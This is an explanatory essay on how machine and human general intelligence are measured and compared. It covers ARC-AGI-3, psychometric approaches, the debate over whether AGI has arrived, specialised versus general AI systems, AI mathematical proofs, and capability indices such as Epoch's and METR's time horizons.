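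ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that in one run in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It reports that ARC-AGI-3's designers had wrongly expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games.

Counting only moves leaves out the expense. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it was far more expensive. A run in which it scored 99.9% cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game plus a small bonus.

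It is also hard to know what a model has already learned. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the right colour names for the numbers in the grids, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training. The designers therefore made the third version's private games unlike its public ones. The people tested also have years of experience that nobody has measured, so the scores don't fully separate learning from prior knowledge for people or models.

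ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of the test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Such tests are a good way to find what machines still can't do. But the designers keep only tasks that some people can solve, so the tests can't reveal anything that machines can learn and people can't.

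### One scale for every mind

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, wants tests that aren't based on human abilities. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) sets out the project, which he and his colleagues call universal psychometrics. They aim to measure the abilities of people, animals, programs and even groups on common terms. An ape might be rewarded with fruit for a right answer and a program with a number, but the difficulty of a task would depend on the task itself.

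One of his early tests, from the late 1990s, shows how this could work. The test-taker has to continue a series of letters:

a, d, g, j, …

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The answer to the first is m, because each step skips two letters. The answer to the second is g, because the series alternates between one sequence going backwards from a and another going forwards two letters at a time. Hernández-Orallo rated the first series 9 and the second 12, based on the length of the shortest program that generates each one and how long the program takes to run. People made more mistakes on series with higher ratings, although he had not used human results to set the ratings.

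The test still contains a human prior, since nobody can solve it without knowing the alphabet. But a test without familiar objects or language leaves out much of what helps people learn. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave people and a simple learning program the same abstract tasks, in which they had to find out which moves brought rewards. The program did about as well as the people. Few would conclude that it was as intelligent as a person, and the researchers took the result as a reason to question their test.

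Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all minds, but a common measure of difficulty can still be useful. Researchers could use it to show that a crow and a program solve equally hard problems of some kind, even if they can't use it to decide which kinds of problem should count.

### An AGI score from human intelligence tests

The test that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 takes the opposite approach and starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It gives ten points each to general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability has narrower parts with their own tests. A machine that matched a well-educated adult on everything would score 100%.

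GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from experience as people do. OpenAI's later models would probably score higher on reasoning about new problems, judging by their results on ARC-AGI-3.

Adding up scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A machine that can't form lasting memories could still score 90%, yet a person with that condition needs constant care. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* penalises uneven abilities, which cuts GPT-5's score to about 24%.

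Borrowing a theory of human differences also creates a problem. Psychologists can estimate what a person knows from a short vocabulary test because human abilities tend to go together in known ways. Machines may not have the same pattern. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests but could do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues' test is much broader, so no such program could pass it. But we may still learn less from a machine's high score in any one area than from a person's.

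### Two ways to underrate a machine

Tests designed for people can also make a machine look less capable than it is. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes of this kind, which resemble the one Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

They call one "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a language model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it, when something incidental may have caused the failure. Similarly, a nervous student can fail an exam in a subject they know well.

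In July 2026, for example, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games, and described the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The software that connected the model to the games deleted its private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and it lost the oldest moves too once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

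Whether such help is fair depends on whether memory is part of the ability being tested. Chollet said in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not software made specially for the test. ARC Prize now publishes scores both with the company's own memory features and with a standard setup, in which the model has to decide what to write down. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the memory features but 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard setup. That may be right, but the people who took the test didn't forget their plans after every move, so the setup with memory seems the fairer comparison.

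People can misuse this kind of excuse. When models failed at analogies that used a shuffled alphabet, some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while others blamed the models' poor counting. If every failure can be excused, no test can show that a machine lacks an ability. Researchers can check an excuse by removing the supposed obstacle and testing again, as OpenAI did.

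Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks a real ability if it doesn't use the human method.

Their example is addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small neural network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again at 0 after 112. A person would work out 100 + 50 = 150, then subtract 113 to get 37. The network converted the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometry. In effect, it turned a dial by 100/113 of a full circle and then by another 50/113, which left it pointing at 37. The researchers trained the network on less than a third of the possible sums, and it learned to do nearly all the others correctly.

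No person adds this way, but the network could clearly add on that clock, since it solved sums that weren't in its training data, which a table of memorised answers couldn't do. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how widely it works rather than by how closely it resembles the human one. By that measure the network's ability was real but narrow, because it handled only 113 numbers.

They also answer the objection that people are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language, and so the only proper standard for models that learned from human writing. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions a machine must meet.

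### Has AGI already arrived?

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case, and several philosophers reply in the comments.

Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They argue that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains, and should judge machines the same way. Current language models perform at an expert level in many fields, which is more than anyone requires of a person to call them intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

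Chen and colleagues think some objections hold machines to a standard that nobody applies elsewhere. Critics say general intelligence needs a body, but people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Critics also say the models need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who reached it in a year. The two are equally good at chess, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. The two sides therefore disagree about what intelligence is, which no test result can settle.

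The philosopher Daniel Story objects that the commentary is inconsistent because it defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to expect a machine to do human tasks that involve moving a body. The alien on the radio may be intelligent, Story says, but by this definition it doesn't have AGI. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for exceptions. Either reply might work, but both keep human abilities as the standard and only shorten the list of abilities a machine needs.

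Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A huge table could in principle list a good reply to every possible typed message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He argues that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when intelligence is the best explanation for it, so it matters how the system came about. Similarly, a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people make convincing fakes.

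Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence about a person than about a machine, as Chollet's point about chess also shows. But the table is a poor explanation of what current models do. Even if messages were limited to 100 letters and spaces, it would need about 10^143 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because the table is meant only to show that good answers are possible in principle without intelligence. He adds that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large, and cites language models as proof. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

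Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, questions a step in Chen and colleagues' argument that bears directly on LeCun's. They call the view that even humans lack general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". They assume that people have general intelligence and think Turing would have assumed it too. Easwaran doubts this. Turing showed that one machine can carry out any computation, but he didn't make the same claim about intelligence. A machine that imitates another usually runs much more slowly, which Easwaran suggests could make it much less intelligent, especially if the intelligence is in the program it is following. He thinks Legg and Hutter have made the best case for universal intelligence.

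It is strange to call the view that human intelligence is specialised disconnected from AI discourse when LeCun and Chollet are among its best-known supporters. Chen and colleagues don't need to dismiss it, though. Their definition requires only that machines do almost everything people can do, and a machine could meet it even if people were highly specialised. Meeting it would show that machines are about as general as people, but not how general people are.

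### Which people?

Whether a machine has reached "human level" also depends on which humans it has to match. For ARC-AGI-3, members of the public came to a centre in San Francisco and got one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each one. In the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game beat it, while only two of the 14 who tried another did.

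The scoring raises the human standard further. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it, so those who got stuck don't count. An earlier version used the second-best player's number of moves, but ARC Prize decided this gave too much weight to luck.

OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its memory intact, scored 38.3%, which looks far from "human level" if people can solve everything but is only about ten points below that estimate. Similarly, typical people averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. An AI that scored 70% would have beaten most people and still seemed to lack something that people have. A human score of 100% describes a group in which only one or two members need to be able to solve each puzzle.

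The right standard depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether a machine could replace a bookkeeper should compare it with ordinary bookkeepers, while someone who asks whether machines can do everything humanity can do should compare them with the best person at each task. Where the human testers come from also matters. Michael Cole's Kpelle participants sorted objects differently from what the researchers expected until he changed the instructions, and a panel from San Francisco can't show how people with little experience of screens would do at these games. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score puts it well above the average human tester and at least equal to the typical successful one, but it doesn't show whether the model would beat the best player on every level.

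## Do specialised AI systems beat general ones?

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues agree with Chollet that human intelligence is specialised, but they reject his view that researchers should measure AI against it. In February 2026 they proposed that AI researchers aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI) instead of AGI. They also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, and recent results can help test that prediction.

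### A goal without the word "general"

An SAI can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all of them at once. The measure of an SAI is how fast it learns new tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues think a goal for the field should be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they find that none of the well-known definitions of AGI meets all three criteria. They say Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence isn't feasible with finite resources. They consider the standard Hendrycks and colleagues use, a well-educated adult, inconsistent because it treats a human range of abilities as general. OpenAI's standard, "most economically valuable work", can't be assessed, they argue, because testers would have to keep adding jobs to the list.

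That last objection applies to SAI too. To show that a system can learn to beat people at any task, testers would need the same endless list, or at least a fair sample of it. They would also have to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. The paper mentions economic value and agreement within society as possible standards but doesn't choose one.

How fast a system learns also depends on whether speed is measured by time or by amount of practice. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. It learned in far less time than any person could, but it needed far more games, playing millions against itself. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes another measure of adaptability, the number of settings that people still have to choose by hand, with zero as the ideal.

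Presenting SAI as an alternative to generality is odd, because an SAI would be more general than any person if generality includes what a system can learn. Most definitions of AGI require less, since a machine only has to match people. The paper's real objections are to the word and to the idea that one finished system should do everything.

AlphaZero used the same learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The method was general, at least among board games, though each network was specialised. Hassabis could accept an SAI of this kind and keep most of his position, because he was also defending a general ability to learn.

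### Why specialists might win

Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should be a different one from the AI that folds laundry. One reason they give is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is true, but nobody needs a system that does infinitely many tasks.

With a finite number of tasks, whether specialised systems beat general ones depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, and each takes 100 units of training. If 60 of those units teach skills that help with every task, such as reading, a hundred separate specialists need 10,000 units in total, while one generalist needs 60 + 100 × 40 = 4,060. Training a specialist for a single task still takes only 100 units, but a general system has many more customers, so a company can afford to spend far more on it.

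Their other argument is that tasks interfere with each other. A neural network learns through small changes to its connections, and a change that reduces errors on one task can increase them on another. In 2019, Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook found this interference when they trained a network of fixed size on more and more languages. At first the network got better at the less common languages, because training on similar ones helped. Beyond a certain point, its performance fell. A larger network made up much of the loss, so interference depends partly on the network's size.

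Many large models reduce interference by dividing some of their layers into small networks called experts and sending each piece of text to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as evidence that even general models depend on specialisation. However, the experts don't necessarily correspond to recognisable subjects. In 2024 Mistral AI reported that its Mixtral model used its experts in much the same way for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers.

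The paper's prediction is also hard to test, because a general model can contain specialised parts. The paper predicts that a system for both proteins and laundry will probably fall short of a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization". If a general model won, a defender of the prediction could always say that it had specialised internally. A fairer rule is to call a model general if the same trained network handles all the tasks, whatever its parts do. A person with separate brain systems for faces and language can still be general in this sense.

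### A contest specialist and its successor

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a comparison that helps distinguish specialised training from specialised tools. OpenAI gave o1, a general reasoning model, extra training on hard programming problems. It then added a human-designed procedure for choosing which of the model's many attempts to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, was specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI later compared it with o3, a newer general model, using simulated contests from the website CodeForces.

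| System | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors it outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | 93% |
| The same, without programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96% |
| The same, with the full selection procedure (o1-ioi) | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The extra training added 134 points to o1's rating, and the tools added another 407. But o3 was rated 510 points higher than the resulting specialised system, enough to place above it in about 19 contests out of 20.

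At the Olympiad, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. This earned 213 points, about the middle of the field, while 50 random choices would have earned about 156. OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems and simply submitted the 50 attempts, out of 1,024, that had used the most computation. o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's answers with those of its faster solution.

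Specialisation still clearly helped when the underlying model stayed the same, though it helped less than moving to the next general model. OpenAI also used much more computing power to train o3 than o1, and nobody gave o3 the same extra training to see whether it would improve further.

Tools designed for contests can still help a general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with a similar procedure for grouping, ranking and submitting programs. The resulting system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

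Goldfeder and colleagues could accept most of this. They agree that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. For example, o3's self-taught checks beat a procedure designed by people. But they claim that a system still gains from concentrating on one subject, and o1's extra 134 points support that claim.

### Proteins and Olympiad problems

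AlphaFold is their main example of a successful specialist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind had trained it on known structures and designed it to use the sequences of related proteins, which give clues to the shape because parts that touch tend to change together during evolution.

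This shows how good a specialist can be, but it had no serious general rival at the time. Its successors have become broader, though they are still specialists compared with a language model. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It did better than many tools built for just one of these tasks, probably because the same physics governs them all. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere released in 2025, also predicts how strongly a possible drug will bind to a protein. A general model can also run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, as a biologist would.

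Mathematics has moved further towards general systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and came one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

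A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning and some advice on Olympiad problems, so it wasn't purely a generalist. OpenAI said its model relied on general methods. Aristotle, a specialised system from Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, also solved five.

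### The proofs of autumn 2026

By late 2026, AI was solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades.

| Result | Announced | System |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | 8 September | Unreleased OpenAI model, run as about 10,000 agents |
| The Unique Games Conjecture and hundreds of other results | 6 October | Unreleased OpenAI model, mostly as a single agent |
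| The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | 20 November | Claude, working with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | 23 November | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in separate proofs |

None of these seems to be a specialist like AlphaProof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" that the company was working to release. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the model had extra training in mathematics, so specialised training may have played a part.

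The Navier–Stokes proof took a much larger effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it. They needed 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The same model also did very well at the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it could handle both formal proofs about fluids and unfamiliar puzzles.

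General models had also helped with a rival proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked on the problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison recounts that they had a breakthrough in August. This is evidence that general models can assist experts, which is a weaker claim than that they can succeed from a single prompt.

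The proofs appear to go beyond rearranging familiar arguments. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", but also that the paper was too badly written to read without help from AI.

Mathematics may still be a favourable subject for these models. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, wonders whether the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis extends far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. A model might solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle with a practical task such as planning a wedding. The proofs show that a system can do research mathematics without specialising in it, but not how good it is at everything else.

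Specialised systems also remain more energy-efficient. A chess program on a phone needs very little electricity to beat any person, and using a large language model for the same purpose would be wasteful. The paper's claim is easier to defend if "beat" means "do the same job with less energy".

### Do long answers defeat language models?

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that language models are a poor route to SAI. These models write one small piece of text at a time, each based on what came before, and the paper says their errors "diverge exponentially" as the text gets longer. LeCun has given the reasoning as a formula. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance that all n steps are right is

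(1 − e)^n

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean. If a model averaged one mistake per million lines, its chance of getting every line right would be about one in 36 million. Yet Williams reports that independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs and found every step valid.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. A model can write part of a proof, run Lean, see an error and try again. o3 did something similar with its slow programs.

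Checking seems to matter a lot. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. Human experts have also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). LeCun could reply that a language model with a proof checker is more than a language model, and that his argument still applies where no checker exists, as in planning a wedding. That seems reasonable, but it is a much narrower claim than the paper's.

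The paper recommends world models, which learn to predict how a compressed description of a scene will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. A system can use such a model to test a plan before acting on it. Proofs are little help in judging this idea, because its main promise is in the physical world.

Folding laundry is a better test. In 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, a network built on a language model that had also learned from pictures. The company trained π0 on dozens of tasks with seven kinds of robot. After further training on laundry, it could take clothes out of a dryer and fold them. On difficult tasks, broad training followed by specialised training worked better than training on the one task from scratch.

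## Is there one scale from animals through people to superintelligence?

The network that folds laundry and the models that prove theorems can't do each other's tasks on their own. Yet people often talk as if every AI system, animal and person had a place on one line from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this assumption the linear model of intelligence. In its usual form, narrow AI comes first, then AGI at roughly the human level, then superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest.

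The linear model combines three claims: that abilities tend to rise and fall together, that minds have an overall rank, and that AI must pass through a human-like stage on its way to superintelligence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and accepting the first does not require accepting the other two.

### From Aristotle's ladder to Einstein

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle ranked living things from plants, through simpler and then more complex animals, to people. Medieval scholars added angels and God above them. Darwin replaced this ladder with a branching tree, but many psychologists who compared animals kept using the ladder. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised colleagues for comparing fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if each were a stage on the way to the next. Monkeys didn't descend from cats, or cats from rats, and genetic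 studies have since shown that rats are more closely related to monkeys than cats are. So a ranking of living species can't show how intelligence rose step by step among human ancestors, although researchers can still rank the species by their scores on a particular test.

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton sorted people into grades of natural ability, guessed how the races compared, and supposed that the cleverest dogs were superior to the least able people. He later coined the word "eugenics". The philosopher Stephen Cave argues that powerful people repeatedly used claims of superior intelligence to justify slavery, colonial rule and forced sterilisation. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to have found a single scale of intelligence, but it doesn't show that no such scale exists.

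Yudkowsky drew the best-known modern version in 2008. He thought that most people imagine a line from the village idiot to Einstein, and so expect AI to take a long time to cross it. His own line starts with a mouse and continues to a chimpanzee. The village idiot and Einstein come much further along, almost at the same point, because all healthy people have nearly the same kind of brain. An AI that reached the village idiot's level could therefore pass Einstein soon afterwards. Bostrom used a similar pair of diagrams in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called the second "a less anthropomorphic scale?"

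Critics of the diagrams sometimes overlook that both men were attacking a human-centred picture. Few people would dispute the order of the mouse, the chimpanzee and the two humans, but the argument depends on the distances between them, which are much harder to establish. The time machines take to cross the human range might be a clue to those distances, but it varies a lot. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack played about as well as a weak club player, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, AI went from scoring almost nothing to beating the human baseline on most levels in about six months.

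### Many kinds of ability and no agreed weights

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the idea that every improvement in a program moves AI along a line towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to counting a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress towards a Moon landing. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as systems that people hailed as first steps.

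In hindsight, Deep Blue's methods led to almost nothing outside games, while GPT-3 was a step towards something more general, since OpenAI went on to build much more capable models from the same basic kind of network. So a narrow success can be a first step towards a more general system, but impressive performance alone doesn't show whether it is.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has a measurement that could rank them. Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which different minds combine in different proportions, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

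Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that no weighting of tasks is neutral, which makes the argument more precise. If one reasonable formula for combining scores gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about as reasonable will give a very different number. For example, suppose three AI systems have these scores out of 100 for desk work and housework.

| | Desk work | Housework | Overall, if both count equally | Overall, if desk work counts for 80% |
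|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | 90 | 20 | 55 | 76 |
| Household robot | 60 | 80 | 70 | 64 |
| Later model | 95 | 85 | 90 | 93 |

The research model scores higher than the household robot when desk work counts for more than two-thirds of the total. Neither weighting is correct in general, but an accountant looking for an assistant would favor the one that emphasizes desk work.

But the later model beats both of the others whatever the weights, because it is better at both kinds of work. Kelly goes too far, because a machine that did everything better than people would likewise be smarter than them on any weighting, however many dimensions intelligence has. Kelly also doubts that anyone could build such a machine, because engineers always have to trade one strength for another. But trade-offs don't prevent a system with far more resources from being better at everything. An ordinary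 phone today, for example, beats a computer from 1980 on speed, memory and weight.

How often one mind is better than another at everything depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Suppose two minds differ in ten abilities. If the abilities are unrelated, whichever mind is better at the first has a one-in-two chance of being better at each of the other nine, so the chance that one mind is better at all ten is 1 in 512. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the chance is 2 in 11, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. At 0.8, it is still slightly less than half. So abilities can correlate quite strongly and still leave many pairs of minds with no clear order.

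Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human skills correlate poorly. This is a weak part of their case, because people's scores on different mental tests do correlate, whatever the reason. But correlations among people can't show how an AI system's abilities are related.

### One factor in AI scores

Language models' scores correlate across tests even more strongly than people's do. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the results of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with about half in human test batteries. The same year, Hernández-Orallo, Conway and two colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language prediction.

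The 85% is less impressive than it looks. The leaderboard included both tiny and very large models, and if psychologists tested toddlers together with professors, nearly all their tests would correlate too. Many of the models were also altered copies of the same few originals, so they weren't 1,232 independent cases. Still, larger and better-trained language models do better at almost everything, which makes a rough ranking of them useful, though Deep Blue or a crow wouldn't have a sensible place in it.

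Epoch AI, a research group, turns this pattern into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a benchmark (a standard test for AI), and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With α at 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Two models that score 88% and 27% are therefore three units apart. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit many models' scores on many benchmarks, so it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests.

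The units are arbitrary. Epoch first rated GPT-5's capability at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. Lewis argues that even the gaps between models aren't real measurements, because they depend on the choice of σ. On every benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%, but no experiment has shown that these are equal improvements in ability. The benchmarks also change with the models, because designers want tests that distinguish between current models. If AI progress slowed and designers responded with tests that picked out finer differences, the index could keep rising steadily.

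Lewis accepts that such scores are reasonable evidence of which model is better. When he replaced each model's index value with its rank, the values and ranks correlated at about 0.97, so the graph of progress looked much the same. If he is right, the index can support the order of the points on Yudkowsky's line but not the distances between them.

The index also covers only abilities that someone has turned into a benchmark. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, including the top two models on Epoch's index, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

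### How long would it take a person?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses human working time as its scale. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, so it has nothing to do with how long the AI works. METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

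chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86 would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

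The growth rate seems to be more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. He couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time too.

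Equal increases in the time a task takes people don't make it equally harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis points out that if an extra hour always meant the same gain in ability, Claude Opus 4.6 would have improved on Opus 4.5 by more than Opus 4.5 had improved on having no AI at all.

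A single horizon also doesn't show how uneven a model's performance is. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so one model might have a horizon of minutes for some kinds of work and days for others.

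AI models are weak at work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

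Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. His measure is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths he infers from the models' Epoch scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's.

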